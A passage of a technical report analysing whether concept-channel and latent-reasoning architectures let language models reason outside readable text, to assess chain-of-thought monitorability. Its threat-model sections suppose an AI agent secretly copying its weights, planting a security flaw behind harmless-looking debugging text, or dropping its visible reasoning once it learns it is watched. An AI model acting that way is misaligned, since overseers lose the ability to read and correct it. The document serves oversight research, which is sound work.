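Neither paper examines what its codes mean, though Liu and colleagues report how often the model uses them. In their early experiments, most inputs matched the same few codebook entries, a failure known as codebook collapse. They fixed this by passing the entries through a small network, after which the model used nearly 100% of them. But the model can use an entry that doesn't stand for anything a person would recognise.

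The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* contains some evidence that the channel affects what the model does. The team froze the rest of the model and retrained only the 17 million parameters in the codebooks and the heads that predict the weights. The average on two mathematics tests rose from 30.6 to 34.8, and a trivia score rose from 40.3 to 49.5. Retraining can also change what a codebook entry contributes to the output, so anyone who had named the entries would have to check the names again.

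Codebook entries would be difficult to name. An SAE feature's vector is as long as the whole hidden state, but an entry in NCP-ArchPreview covers only 128 of the 4,096 numbers in a concept vector. The model splits the vector by position rather than by meaning, so an idea may be spread over many codebooks, and the same entry may contribute to many ideas.

The averaging adds a more serious problem, because the vector the decoder uses may not match any code. In the worked example, A1 has the largest weight, but the predicted (0.4, 0.4) is equally far from A1 and A2. The weights are also never zero, so all 4,096 entries contribute at least slightly, whereas CoCoMix's top-K step drops most concepts. A list of the top entry from each codebook would be a fair summary if nearly all the weight usually fell on those entries, but neither paper reports how concentrated the weights are.

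A weight of 0.5 also doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that a certain concept comes next. CoCoMix trains its concept scores against labels, but here the training loss depends only on the resulting vector. If a text could continue in two very different ways, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of their vectors, which may represent neither continuation.

NCP-ArchPreview also has extra connections that carry the Concept Module's hidden states into every decoder layer without passing through the codebook. Even a perfect reading of the codebook weights would therefore miss some of what the module sends. Removing these connections might fix this with little harm to performance, since removing all the connections between modules, including these, raised the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model by only 0.005. A separate concern is that the module takes its own predicted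 concepts as input during generation, and reasoning could run through this loop without appearing in text.

Learned codes can be readable under stricter conditions. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, added codebooks to existing models and trained them further. Each codebook replaced a vector with the sum of a few whole codes, so every code was either fully on or off. They first tested this on number sequences from an artificial system with 100 known states. Codes identified the states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the network's best single units. In language models with up to 410 million parameters, they found codes for months of the year and for negative emotions. Switching on the codes for a topic made the model write about it.

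The codebooks made the model more readable but worse at predicting text. With codebooks in all 24 layers, the loss of the 410-million-parameter model that Tamkin and colleagues analysed rose from 2.41 to 2.74, about the loss of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. A single concept channel with strict on-or-off codes would probably raise the loss much less.

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) interprets the codes for a frozen model by collecting the tokens that fall under each one. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) tests whether codes capture distinct concepts or merely compress whole sentences. It found that sentences with the same label shared 2.1 to 7.6 times as many codes as sentences with similar words but different labels. Researchers could try similar tests on ConceptLM or NCP-ArchPreview. If the tests succeeded on ConceptLM,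 researchers could name its quantized concepts, dₘ. Anyone using those names to monitor the model would still have to show that they describe the blends that reach the decoder.

### Concepts that decode to sentences

An earlier design from Meta avoids the naming problem by using sentences as concepts. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, represent each sentence as a vector in SONAR, an existing space that covers up to 200 languages. The model reads a series of these vectors and predicts the next one. *SONAR* (2023) supplies decoders that turn the vectors back into text, so a person can read any predicted concept as a sentence. Barrault and colleagues tried training with squared error, which has the averaging problem described above, and with diffusion, which produces one specific vector by removing noise in steps. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) keeps the sentence vectors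 but trains the model on the probability of the words they decode to. Like CoCoMix, these models depend on a representation that someone else trained beforehand. The decoded sentence is also the model's output, so reading it doesn't reveal how the model arrived at it.

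## How do latent chain-of-thought methods take reasoning out of text?

Unlike concept channels, latent chain-of-thought methods remove the written steps, mainly because writing is slow. Each token requires another pass through the model, and many tokens in a chain of thought only make the sentences fluent. Writing also discards information, because the model must reduce a hidden state (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2) to one token out of about 50,000 before it continues.

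### Coconut uses hidden states as input

Coconut, the 2024 method from Meta that later work builds on, feeds the model's top hidden state directly back in as the next input instead of picking a token. This is possible because the hidden state has the same length as a token vector.

A marker after the question switches the model into this latent mode. The model then produces a fixed number of vectors, six in the arithmetic experiments, and a second marker switches it back to text for the answer. Each vector occupies a position in the sequence, so later positions can attend to it.

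Nobody has examples of correct vectors to train on, so Coconut starts from written solutions and replaces them in stages. With two vectors per step, the egg problem (three boxes of twelve eggs, five of them broken) would go like this:

| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31 |
| 1 | two vectors, then 36 − 5 = 31 |
| 2 | four vectors |

The training loss covers only the text after the vectors. At stage 1, the model has to predict "36 − 5 = 31" and the answer, and the gradient passes back through the two vectors and adjusts how the model produces them. The vectors only have to help predict the text that follows, so they don't have to represent "3 × 12 = 36". *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* presents this as an advantage, because the model may find a better representation than language. However, training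 is slower because Coconut has to compute its vectors one after another, so n vectors take n + 1 forward passes. An ordinary model can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

The same paper tested several versions of Coconut on GPT-2, using GSM8K, the school-level math problems mentioned earlier, and ProsQA. In ProsQA, the model has to work out which made-up category a character belongs to from a long list of rules such as "every bompus is a wumpus".

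| Version | GSM8K (%) | ProsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Direct answer without reasoning | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| The stages, but no vectors | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| The stages, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 96.6 |

Without its training stages, Coconut did no better than a model that answers directly, so it depends on written reasoning to train on. The vectors clearly help on GSM8K, where Coconut beat the version with pause tokens by 10 points. But almost all of the gain on ProsQA remains when pause tokens replace the vectors.

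ProsQA was the main evidence for the claim that latent reasoning lets a model search many paths in parallel. A written chain has to commit to one next step, whereas a vector could represent several at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested this by cutting latent reasoning short. On ProsQA and a similar logic test, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all of them. Models with written reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their reasoning tokens to reach their final answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also cite a concurrent study in which models did search in parallel if they learned latent reasoning from scratch, but not if they had first learned to reason in text. So latent reasoning may allow parallel search, but Coconut on GPT-2 is poor evidence for it.

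### CODI matches the result of written reasoning

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes Coconut's weak results on arithmetic to its training in stages. If the model forgets something or learns one stage badly, the errors carry over into the next. CODI instead uses a single training stage, in which the same model is both teacher and student.

As the teacher, the model learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it produces six vectors in the same way as Coconut, except that a small network transforms each hidden state before it goes back in. Both versions end with "The answer is:". The model predicts the start of the answer from its hidden state at that colon, so CODI trains the student's hidden states there to match the teacher's:

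L_KD = (1/M) · Σ |sg(hˡ_teacher) − hˡ_student|, summed over the layers l = 1 to M

L = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · L_KD

M is the number of layers, and the vertical bars stand for the distance between two vectors, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. If the teacher's vector at some layer were (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) and the student's were (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the distance would be 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7. The stop-gradient, sg, makes this loss pull the student towards the teacher and not the other way round. L_teacher and L_student are ordinary next-token losses, and α, β and γ are weights.

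CODI leaves the last written step out of the training data. In the egg problem, the teacher's text would include "3 × 12 = 36" but not "36 − 5 = 31". Otherwise the teacher could copy 31 from the text, and its hidden state at the colon would contain little of the reasoning. When Shen and colleagues kept the last step, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 31.7%. When they removed L_KD instead, accuracy fell to 24.5%, although the model could still reason well in writing. Learning to reason in text therefore doesn't automatically teach a model to reason in vectors, even when it uses the same weights for both.

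CODI checks the reasoning only at the colon, so the model can use the six vectors in any way that produces the right hidden states there. Developers often improve an ordinary model's accuracy by having it write several different chains and taking the most frequent answer. This doesn't work with CODI, because it produces the same vectors every time.

### SIM-CoT ties each vector to a written step

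Harder problems should need more vectors, but Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, found that adding them can make training collapse. Coconut's accuracy dropped to 12.5% when they increased the number of latent steps from four to five. The vectors had become almost identical and had lost most of their information about operators such as plus and minus. Wei and colleagues think this happens because the model isn't trained to use a particular vector for each step.

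SIM-CoT adds a decoder with the same architecture as the main model. The decoder receives one latent vector, zₖ, and has to write out the k-th step of the solution:

L_step = −Σ log p(yₖ,ᵢ | zₖ, yₖ,₁ … yₖ,ᵢ₋₁), summed over every token i of every step k

Here yₖ,ᵢ is the i-th token of step k. In the egg problem, the decoder would have to write "3 × 12 = 36" from z₁ and "36 − 5 = 31" from z₂. If z₁ contains nothing about multiplication, the decoder can't write the first step reliably. Training on the loss then adjusts both the main model and the decoder, so that z₁ carries the missing information. After training, the model can run without the decoder, so it is as fast as before. Training this way raised Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% that Wei and colleagues got with written reasoning.

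Like a concept channel, SIM-CoT ties vectors to human-readable content during training. It uses whole written steps as labels, while CoCoMix uses SAE features, many of which people can name. A step such as "3 × 12 = 36" contains more information than a handful of labels such as "multiplication" and "eggs".

SIM-CoT restricts the contents of its vector less than CoCoMix does. CoCoMix builds its vector entirely from the scores of the predicted concepts, while SIM-CoT's training only ensures that zₖ contains enough information for the decoder to write out the step. The vector may also contain information that the decoder ignores, and the main model receives the whole vector.

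### Fewer tokens, but usually lower accuracy

Dilgren and Wiegreffe retrained the main methods under similar conditions. Their arithmetic data, GSM8k-Aug, expands GSM8K to about 385,000 training problems. Llama-3.2-1B is a Meta model with about 1 billion parameters. The token counts include the latent vectors and the answer.

| Method | GPT-2 accuracy (%) | GPT-2 tokens | Llama-3.2-1B accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2-1B tokens |
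|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.8 | 3.2 | 30.1 | 4.2 |
| Written reasoning | 41.6 | 31.0 | 59.4 | 29.7 |
| Coconut | 33.1 | 9.2 | 35.7 | 10.2 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 12.3 | 56.0 | 13.2 |

On the Llama model, CODI used 56% fewer tokens than written reasoning and scored 3.4 percentage points lower. Shen and colleagues found that CODI took 0.27 seconds per problem on a model of this size, compared with 0.73 for written reasoning and 0.16 for a direct answer. Coconut barely improved on direct answers here, though its results vary a lot between papers. For the same model and test, Wei and colleagues report 33.2%, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite an earlier figure of 45.3%.

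CODI looks good in this comparison, but the written solutions in GSM8k-Aug are bare equations, so there was little text to save. When Shen and colleagues used solutions in full sentences, written reasoning took 1.62 seconds and CODI still took 0.27, making it six times as fast. Its accuracy was 49.7%, against 54.1% for written reasoning. Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens per question, so the possible savings are much larger. Six vectors can handle a few lines of school arithmetic, but that doesn't show that six, or even sixty, could replace a chain that long.

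The results on larger models aren't encouraging. Wei and colleagues tested SIM-CoT, added to CODI, on models with up to 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Written reasoning (%) | CODI (%) | CODI with SIM-CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.4 | 52.7 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.5 | 60.8 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7 | 61.1 | 64.1 |

SIM-CoT trails written reasoning by 7.6 points at 8 billion parameters and by 2.3 at 1 billion, although its abstract describes closing the gap on larger models. It did better on three other arithmetic tests that it hadn't been trained on, where the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.2%, against 62.6% for written reasoning.

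It is also unclear how much the vectors contribute to the benefit. Latent methods learn from written solutions, which a model trained to answer directly never sees. To separate the two effects, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models to work in three modes: direct, written and latent. With CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, direct answers were 2.4 points more accurate than latent reasoning on GSM8k-Aug, and written reasoning was 19.9 points more accurate. In a similar test, another team found latent reasoning 4.9 points more accurate than direct answers. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained separate models, CODI beat direct answers by 26 points. Learning three modes at once may have weakened the latent one, and stopping latent reasoning early in the separately trained models did change some arithmetic answers, so I wouldn't conclude that the vectors are useless. But comparing separately trained models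 probably overstates how much the vectors contribute.

Written reasoning may be a poor baseline outside mathematics. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B on ECQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions. The latent methods CODI and SIM-CoT scored 66.4% and 64.4%, both above written reasoning at 62.9%. But the model that answered directly scored highest, at 68.3%, so this test doesn't show that the latent methods reason well.

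### Looped models add computation but remove no text

A looped model applies the same layers several times before it picks a token. Coconut feeds a hidden state back in as the input at a new position, whereas a looped model sends it through the layers again at the same position. Attention still brings in information from earlier positions during each loop, but the sequence doesn't get longer. A looped model can also write an ordinary chain of thought, with several rounds of unwritten computation before each token.

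Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, present Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens. It has three parts: two opening layers P, a core R of four layers, and two closing layers C. For a text x and r loops:

e = P(x), s₀ = random numbers, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to r, p = C(sᵣ)

The opening layers turn the text into vectors, e. The core then runs in a loop, each time taking e and its previous result, sᵢ₋₁, and the closing layers turn the final result into token probabilities, p. Without e in every loop, the process would be unstable and could drift away from the text. The first loop starts from a random state, which trains the model to reach a similar result wherever it begins.

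With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. The core has about 1.5 billion parameters, so 32 loops take roughly as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. The number of loops varies randomly around an average of 32 during training, so users can choose the number afterward. Loops beyond the first few help on GSM8K problems but not on easy questions. Huginn trains on ordinary next-token prediction, so unlike Coconut and CODI, it doesn't require written solutions.

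Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities, loops its entire stack of layers, normally four times. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. After each loop, a small exit gate gives a probability λ of stopping. The model stops once the accumulated probability reaches a threshold q:

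1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ) ≥ q

Suppose λ is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops. The accumulated probability is then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84, so with q = 0.8 the model stops after the third loop.

A gate trained only to reduce the next-token loss tends to choose the maximum number of loops every time. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate assigns them more probability, and they then get more training and improve further. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues reward the gate for spreading its probability over different numbers of loops. In a second stage, they freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue only if another loop would lower the loss by more than about 0.005.

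They report that the two models match ordinary ones with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. The smaller size mostly saves memory, since four loops through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through a 10-billion-parameter model. In controlled experiments, looping didn't let a model store more facts (capacity stayed at about two bits per parameter), but it did make the model better at combining them. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found something similar with a four-layer model that it looped up to 12 times. On simple reasoning tasks, extra depth from loops improved accuracy 1.19 times as much as the same depth from new layers.

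Each loop adds another full pass through the shared layers, and the memory that attention needs for earlier tokens normally grows with the number of loops (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Faster methods are appearing, and *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports speedups of five to seven times for Huginn at 32 loops with no loss of accuracy.

The open looped models are still few and small. When Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang wrote *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (October 2026), Ouro was the only open family they knew of that reasons well and lets a user vary the number of loops. Its "Thinking" versions write out a chain of thought, and by default each token passes through the 2.6-billion-parameter model's 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layers. Wang and colleagues also mention speculation that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, is a looped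 model. If it is, looping is already in use at a far larger scale than in any of these experiments.

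## Does a concept channel let reasoning bypass written tokens?

A model can reason at length without writing anything down only if information can get from its late layers back to its early ones by some route other than text. CoCoMix provides no such route because its concept vector only passes to later layers. Coconut and looped models are designed to provide one. Whether NCP-ArchPreview does depends on a detail of text generation that its developers describe ambiguously.

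### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The case for expecting reasoning to appear in text comes from Korbak and colleagues, who set it out in July 2025. It has four steps:

1. The most severe harms an AI system could cause, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or secretly copying its own weights to another computer, typically take planning and reasoning.
2. Planning and reasoning take working memory, which means somewhere to keep intermediate results for further use.
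3. A transformer, the layered design with attention behind nearly all leading language models, can only take a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write a token. Any long enough chain of reasoning therefore passes through text.
4. By default, people can understand that text, because the model learned from human writing to use words much as people do.

Korbak and colleagues call the combination of the last two steps the externalized reasoning property.

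The number of unwritten steps is limited because information only moves up through the layers until the model picks a token. Layer 10's output can reach higher layers, at the same position and at later ones, but it can't reach layer 10 or lower layers. A longer question doesn't raise the limit, because extra positions let the model do more steps in parallel but not in sequence.

Suppose each line of a 1,000-line text refers the reader to an earlier line, and a model must work out where a reader who starts at line 1,000 will be after 100 jumps. If each jump takes one layer, a 24-layer model can make at most 24 jumps before it has to write down its position. Once it has written "line 612", it can continue from there, because the token enters at the first layer.

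But the number of steps a person would take is a poor guide to the number a model needs. The model could work out where every line leads after two jumps, all at once, then use that to find where each leads after four, then eight. Seven rounds of this reach 128 jumps, so 24 layers could in principle be enough to answer without writing anything. The argument only covers tasks that have no such shortcut, and it is hard to tell in advance which dangerous tasks lack one.

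### What the argument doesn't guarantee

Even if a task forces a model to write, the argument only implies that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the part an overseer cares about may be missing. For example, a coding agent might write 2,000 words of sensible debugging while also deciding to leave a security hole in place. The agent may need the text as working memory for the debugging but be able to make the decision within a few layers. Korbak and colleagues accept that this could happen even on hard tasks.

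They also distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. Models often write down intentions they could have acted on without writing, which helps monitoring. It is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. The propensity could disappear if a model learned that someone was reading its reasoning, or if training rewarded it for keeping the reasoning short, and the argument from architecture does not rule this out.

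The architecture doesn't make the text readable either, since a model could in principle use ordinary words with meanings of its own. Korbak and colleagues think that pretraining on human text prevents this in current models, but that depends on how training turns out and could stop being true.

They leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage, probably do. But an AI system that people already trust with high-stakes tasks might be able to do great damage with one simple action.

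Finally, the property applies only to "sufficiently difficult" tasks, and that threshold depends on how much a model can do between tokens. Korbak and colleagues call for tests of how well models reason without writing, on agentic tasks as well as questions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's direct-answer results suggest that even a small model can solve many arithmetic problems without the several written steps people would use. A design that lets a model do more between tokens would let it solve harder problems without text.

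### Where each design sends its vector

Whether a vector lets reasoning bypass text depends on which layer it comes from and which layer it goes to. If it re-enters the model at or below the layer that produced it, information can pass through the same layers again without being written out, which creates a hidden loop. If it enters at a higher layer, it is only another step in the model's upward pass through its layers.

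In the larger CoCoMix models, Tack and colleagues insert the vector after layer 6, so it can influence only layers 7 to 24, at its own position and at later ones. At each position, computation ends at layer 24, and the model then picks a token as usual.

The concepts a CoCoMix model predicts at one position can affect those it predicts at the next only through the token in between, because the head that predicts concepts reads layer 6 and earlier concept vectors only enter above that layer. The model therefore can't build an unwritten chain in which each concept leads to the next, whereas Coconut can build one with its vectors.

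The concept vectors stay in the sequence, so an upper layer at position 500 can draw on a concept from position 10 even if the concept never appeared in the text. This gives the model a kind of memory for unwritten information, but ordinary models have it too, because their attention also draws on old hidden states. In both cases, only layers above the one that produced the information can use it.

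CoCoMix adds extra positions to the sequence, but they run in parallel, so they don't allow more sequential steps. They might still help a model solve somewhat harder problems before it has to write, but so might anything that makes a model better at predicting text.

Feeding each concept vector into layer 1 at the next position would be a small design change, but it would completely alter this analysis. Information could then go through layers 1 to 6 once per token, so after 100 tokens it could have passed through 600 layers without ever being written as a word. Like Coconut, such a model would be slow to train, because each position could be computed only after the one before it.

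The GPT-2 versions of ConceptLM take the concept from the bottom of the stack and insert it there too, so no result from a late layer gets back to an early one. Liu and colleagues write that the model "implicitly implements planning before generation", but each predicted concept covers only four tokens.

Coconut sends its vectors from the top layer to the bottom layer at the next position, while a looped model does so at the same position. Korbak and colleagues cite Coconut and the looped model Huginn as examples of architectures that let a model do more serial reasoning in vectors.

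In a looped model, a chain of hidden reasoning normally ends when the model picks a token. Each loop uses what earlier positions computed in the same loop, so the first loop at a new position can use only their first-loop results. To save memory, a developer could store only the final loop's results and let every loop use them. The last loop at one position would then feed the first loop at the next, and a chain of reasoning could continue across positions without passing through a token.

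Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning can't be monitored, and record the decision in the system card, the document released with a model. Developers could easily think a change to how a model stores old results is too minor for such a review.

### Does NCP-ArchPreview have a hidden loop?

In NCP-ArchPreview, information passes through 16 encoder layers, then the Concept Module's 8 layers, then 16 decoder layers. The extra connections between these parts also run only upward. Whether there is a loop depends on what the Concept Module reads while the model generates text.

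The Concept Module may read the average of the encoder's outputs for the four tokens the model has just written. Every concept it reads would then come from text. Alternatively, it may read the concept it had predicted for those four tokens, and information could then pass through its 8 layers repeatedly without becoming a token.

The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* states that the module reads averages from the encoder during training, but that at inference "previously predicted concepts are fed back autoregressively". Taken literally, this describes a hidden loop. Several other details suggest that the model recomputes its concepts from text:

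- The developers elsewhere use "fed back" for sending predicted concepts to the token-level layers, which would involve no loop.
- They insert each predicted concept only after the model has processed "the token states used to predict its target", so the prediction seems to start from tokens.
- In an experiment with a smaller model that drafts text for the main one, they took the concept from the last complete group of four tokens.
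- The encoder has to process every written token anyway, so recomputing the averages would cost almost nothing.

ConceptLM, the model's predecessor, provides similar evidence. Liu and colleagues explain that predicting the next concept requires the complete encoder hidden states of the previous group.

Recomputation therefore seems more likely, but the description is unclear. The team's released inference scripts should settle the question. Anyone running the model could also replace the last four tokens and check whether the Concept Module's input changes, which it would if the model recomputes its concepts but not if it reuses its predictions.

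Even if the loop exists, the model was not trained to use it. During training, the Concept Module always read averages from the encoder, so it never had to carry a line of reasoning from one prediction to the next. This could change if the model later trains on text it generates itself.

The loop would also be slow, adding only 8 layers for every four tokens. Over 100 groups, or 400 tokens, a hidden chain could pass through 16 + 8 × 100 + 16 = 832 layers. A chain that used the written tokens could pass through 13,600, with 32 layers for each token and the Concept Module's 8 for each group.

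### Serial depth in a 24-layer model

Serial depth is the number of consecutive steps that information can go through before it has to pass through a written token. The table counts each layer as one step and applies every design to a model with 24 ordinary layers. The figures are this report's own calculations from the designs, not the developers' published results.

| Design | Where the vector comes from | Where it re-enters | Calculation | Serial depth |
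|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | no extra vector | – | 24 | 24 |
| CoCoMix | layer 6 | layer 7 | 6 + 18 | 24 |
| NCP-ArchPreview, if it recomputes concepts from tokens | top of the Concept Module | layer 13 | 12 + 6 + 12 | 30 |
| NCP-ArchPreview, if it reuses its predictions | top of the Concept Module | bottom of the Concept Module, and layer 13 | 12 + 6 × groups + 12 | 30 for one group, 624 for 100 |
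| Looped model, four loops | layer 24 | layer 1, same position | 24 × 4 | 96 |
| Coconut, six latent vectors | layer 24 | layer 1, next position | 24 × 7 | 168 |

In the rows for NCP-ArchPreview, the Concept Module has a quarter as many layers as the encoder and decoder together, as in the actual model. Coconut's calculation has a factor of seven because six vectors take seven passes. The looped model's figure assumes that each loop reads only the same loop's results at earlier positions. The count leaves out small extra steps such as CoCoMix's prediction head.

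CoCoMix leaves serial depth unchanged. If NCP-ArchPreview recomputes its concepts, it gains six layers of serial depth, but an ordinary model with 30 layers would have the same gain. Developers have always been able to fit more reasoning between tokens by building deeper models.

Coconut's six latent vectors give it a total depth of 168 layers over seven passes. A written chain of six tokens also takes seven passes and has the same depth, but a reader can see those tokens. The latent vectors therefore hide only as many steps as a very short phrase would allow. By comparison, a written chain of 1,000 tokens passes through about 24,000 layers.

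The concern is that the design doesn't limit the number of vectors to six. With 1,000 vectors, the depth would be 24,024 layers, and the model would produce no readable text before the answer. Adding vectors can make training collapse, but Wei and colleagues designed SIM-CoT to prevent that, so this obstacle may not last. The two kinds of loop can also be combined. Six latent vectors in a model with four loops would give a depth of 7 × 96 = 672 layers.

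A looped model's lower figure is also harder to compare with Coconut's, because it applies to every token. A looped model that writes out its reasoning can do four times as many steps before each token as the same model without loops. Readers would still see a chain of thought, but it might leave out steps that the model would have to write without loops.

Serial depth only limits what a model could do. Coconut and CODI have almost the same depth when each uses six vectors, yet CODI solved far more of the arithmetic problems when Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested both on Llama-3.2-1B. Performance evidently depends heavily on what the model has learned to do with the steps.

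### How much information fits in a vector?

A continuous vector can hold much more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000). NCP-ArchPreview uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, each vector takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much.

The concept channels differ in how much of this room they allow. The following upper limits are also an original calculation, again with 16 bits per number:

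| What carries the information | Calculation | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 | log₂ 128,000 | 17 |
| NCP-ArchPreview concept, if it used one whole entry per codebook | 32 × log₂ 128 | 224 |
| CoCoMix concept vector | 362 for the choice of concepts + 32 × 16 for their scores | about 870 |
| Hidden state in the 386-million-parameter CoCoMix model | 1,024 × 16 | 16,384 |
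| Hidden state in NCP-ArchPreview | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |

CoCoMix's top-K step makes its channel fairly narrow. If the step keeps 32 of 32,768 concepts, the vector can hold about 5% as much information as the hidden state beside it. NCP-ArchPreview's channel is wider because the model passes on blends of codebook entries. If it passed on whole entries, the channel would be narrower than CoCoMix's. Each of the 32 codebooks has 128 weights that must add up to 1, so 127 can vary freely. Together, the codebooks allow up to 4,064 independent numbers in a vector of 4,096, so they limit the range of possible vectors but barely reduce the amount of detail a vector can hold.

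However, a model may not use all of a vector's capacity. Training teaches it to put information in a vector only if doing so lowers the loss, and later layers may not be able to detect small differences between vectors. On the ProsQA logic test, for example, Coconut did almost as well with pause tokens, which add no information, as with its vectors. The model apparently used almost none of the thousands of bits available on that test, although the vectors did matter on arithmetic.

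The drafting experiment in the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* gives a rough indication of what the model's concept vectors contain. A small drafting model proposes up to 16 tokens at a time, and the main model keeps those that match its own predictions. The drafter already received five of the main model's hidden states, and adding a concept vector raised the average number of tokens accepted per round from 5.93 to 6.18. The concepts seem to contain some useful information about the next few tokens, but little that the drafter couldn't already get from the hidden states.

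Tokens don't use their full capacity either. The largest CoCoMix model had a perplexity of 13.9 on web text, so each token carried on average about log₂ 13.9 = 3.8 bits of information that the model couldn't predict from the preceding text. The gap between what vectors and tokens carry in practice could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap in capacity.

Comparing CoCoMix's concept vector with a token is misleading. The model computes the vector entirely from the hidden state at the same position, and that hidden state also passes to the next layer, so the vector may make some of the information easier to use but can't add any.

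Whether a model can reason without text depends more on where a vector goes than on how much information it holds. A written chain of thought carries at most 17 bits per token, yet it lets a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't, because each token goes back to the first layer. CoCoMix's vector can hold about 50 times as much, but it can't carry a result from layer 24 back to layer 1.

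## How much can be read from a concept channel, or changed through it?

Tack and colleagues claim that people can inspect and modify the concepts a CoCoMix model predicts, and so guide its reasoning. To do so, a person reads or changes the scores in zₜ, from which the model builds its concept vector. The published examples show that changing these scores can affect what the model writes, but they are much weaker evidence that the concepts reveal how the model reasons.

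### Eight steering examples

The researchers multiplied the score of a chosen concept by constants between −10 and 10 while the 386-million-parameter model generated text. They also adjusted the same concept in GPT-2's SAE to check that it had a similar effect in both models. With the prompt "The best platform for buying tickets is the", raising a concept related to site addresses made both models produce a web address, which neither did without steering.

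The preprint and its appendix contain eight steered texts from CoCoMix, covering six concepts and two prompts:

| Prompt | Concept raised | What the CoCoMix model wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| The best platform for buying tickets is the | site address | Ticketmaster.com |
| | year/month | "the end of the year", in garbled text |
| | dollar | a ticket price of $25 |
| | phone | buying tickets with an iPhone |
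| Latent concept modeling is a | year/month | helping the community by the end of the year |
| | phone | a relational database |
| | politics/law | White House policy |
| | aggressive tone | not being sure "what is going on here" |

Six of the eight texts clearly contain the concept. Tack and colleagues count the second "phone" text as a success, although it doesn't mention phones. The same concept made GPT-2 write about Android devices. The "aggressive tone" text sounds more confused than aggressive.

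Eight examples can't establish how often steering works. The preprint gives no success rate, no measure of how much steering harms the writing, and no comparison with raising randomly chosen concepts. The abstract of the ICLR version by Tack and colleagues repeats the claim about transparency word for word, again without numbers to support it. Every published example raises a concept, but an overseer might well want to suppress one.

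Multiplying a score is also an awkward way to control it, because scores can be negative. In the earlier rowing boat example, multiplying by 10 would raise "transport" from 1.0 to 10, bringing it into the top K, but would lower "sport" from −1.0 to −10. Anyone who wants more of a concept has to check the sign of its score first or set the score to a fixed value.

Finally, a concept at ten times its usual score may have effects that it doesn't have at its usual score. To learn whether the model ordinarily relies on a concept, researchers would have to remove it when it appears at its usual score and see whether the output changes.

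### Do visible concepts make reasoning visible?

Even if every edit worked as intended, an overseer would still need to know whether the listed concepts reflect the reasoning behind an answer. The design gives several reasons to doubt that they do.

CoCoMix trains its head on the features that most affected GPT-2's prediction of a single next token, so a plan that matters only later may never appear in the head's output. For example, a coding agent might intend to plant a security flaw 40 lines further down. While it writes a harmless import statement, that intention doesn't help predict the next token, so the labels don't train the head to report it.

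Plans can affect nearby words, however. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had planned the rhyme "fight" before it started the second line of a couplet. Replacing "fight" with "light" inside the model changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. An attribution score could in principle detect such a plan, but CoCoMix's labels come from GPT-2, so GPT-2 would have to represent the plan too.

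The next-token loss trains the concept scores too, not just the labels. The model could therefore learn to raise a concept's score where no label marks it, if that helped the layers above. This could make a plan visible, but it could also lead the model to use a concept for something other than what its name suggests.

GPT-2's small size is another limitation, since a larger model may well learn concepts that GPT-2's dictionary lacks. A developer could take the dictionary from a stronger model, but labelling would take more compute, and the new model could still become more capable than the one that supplied the dictionary.

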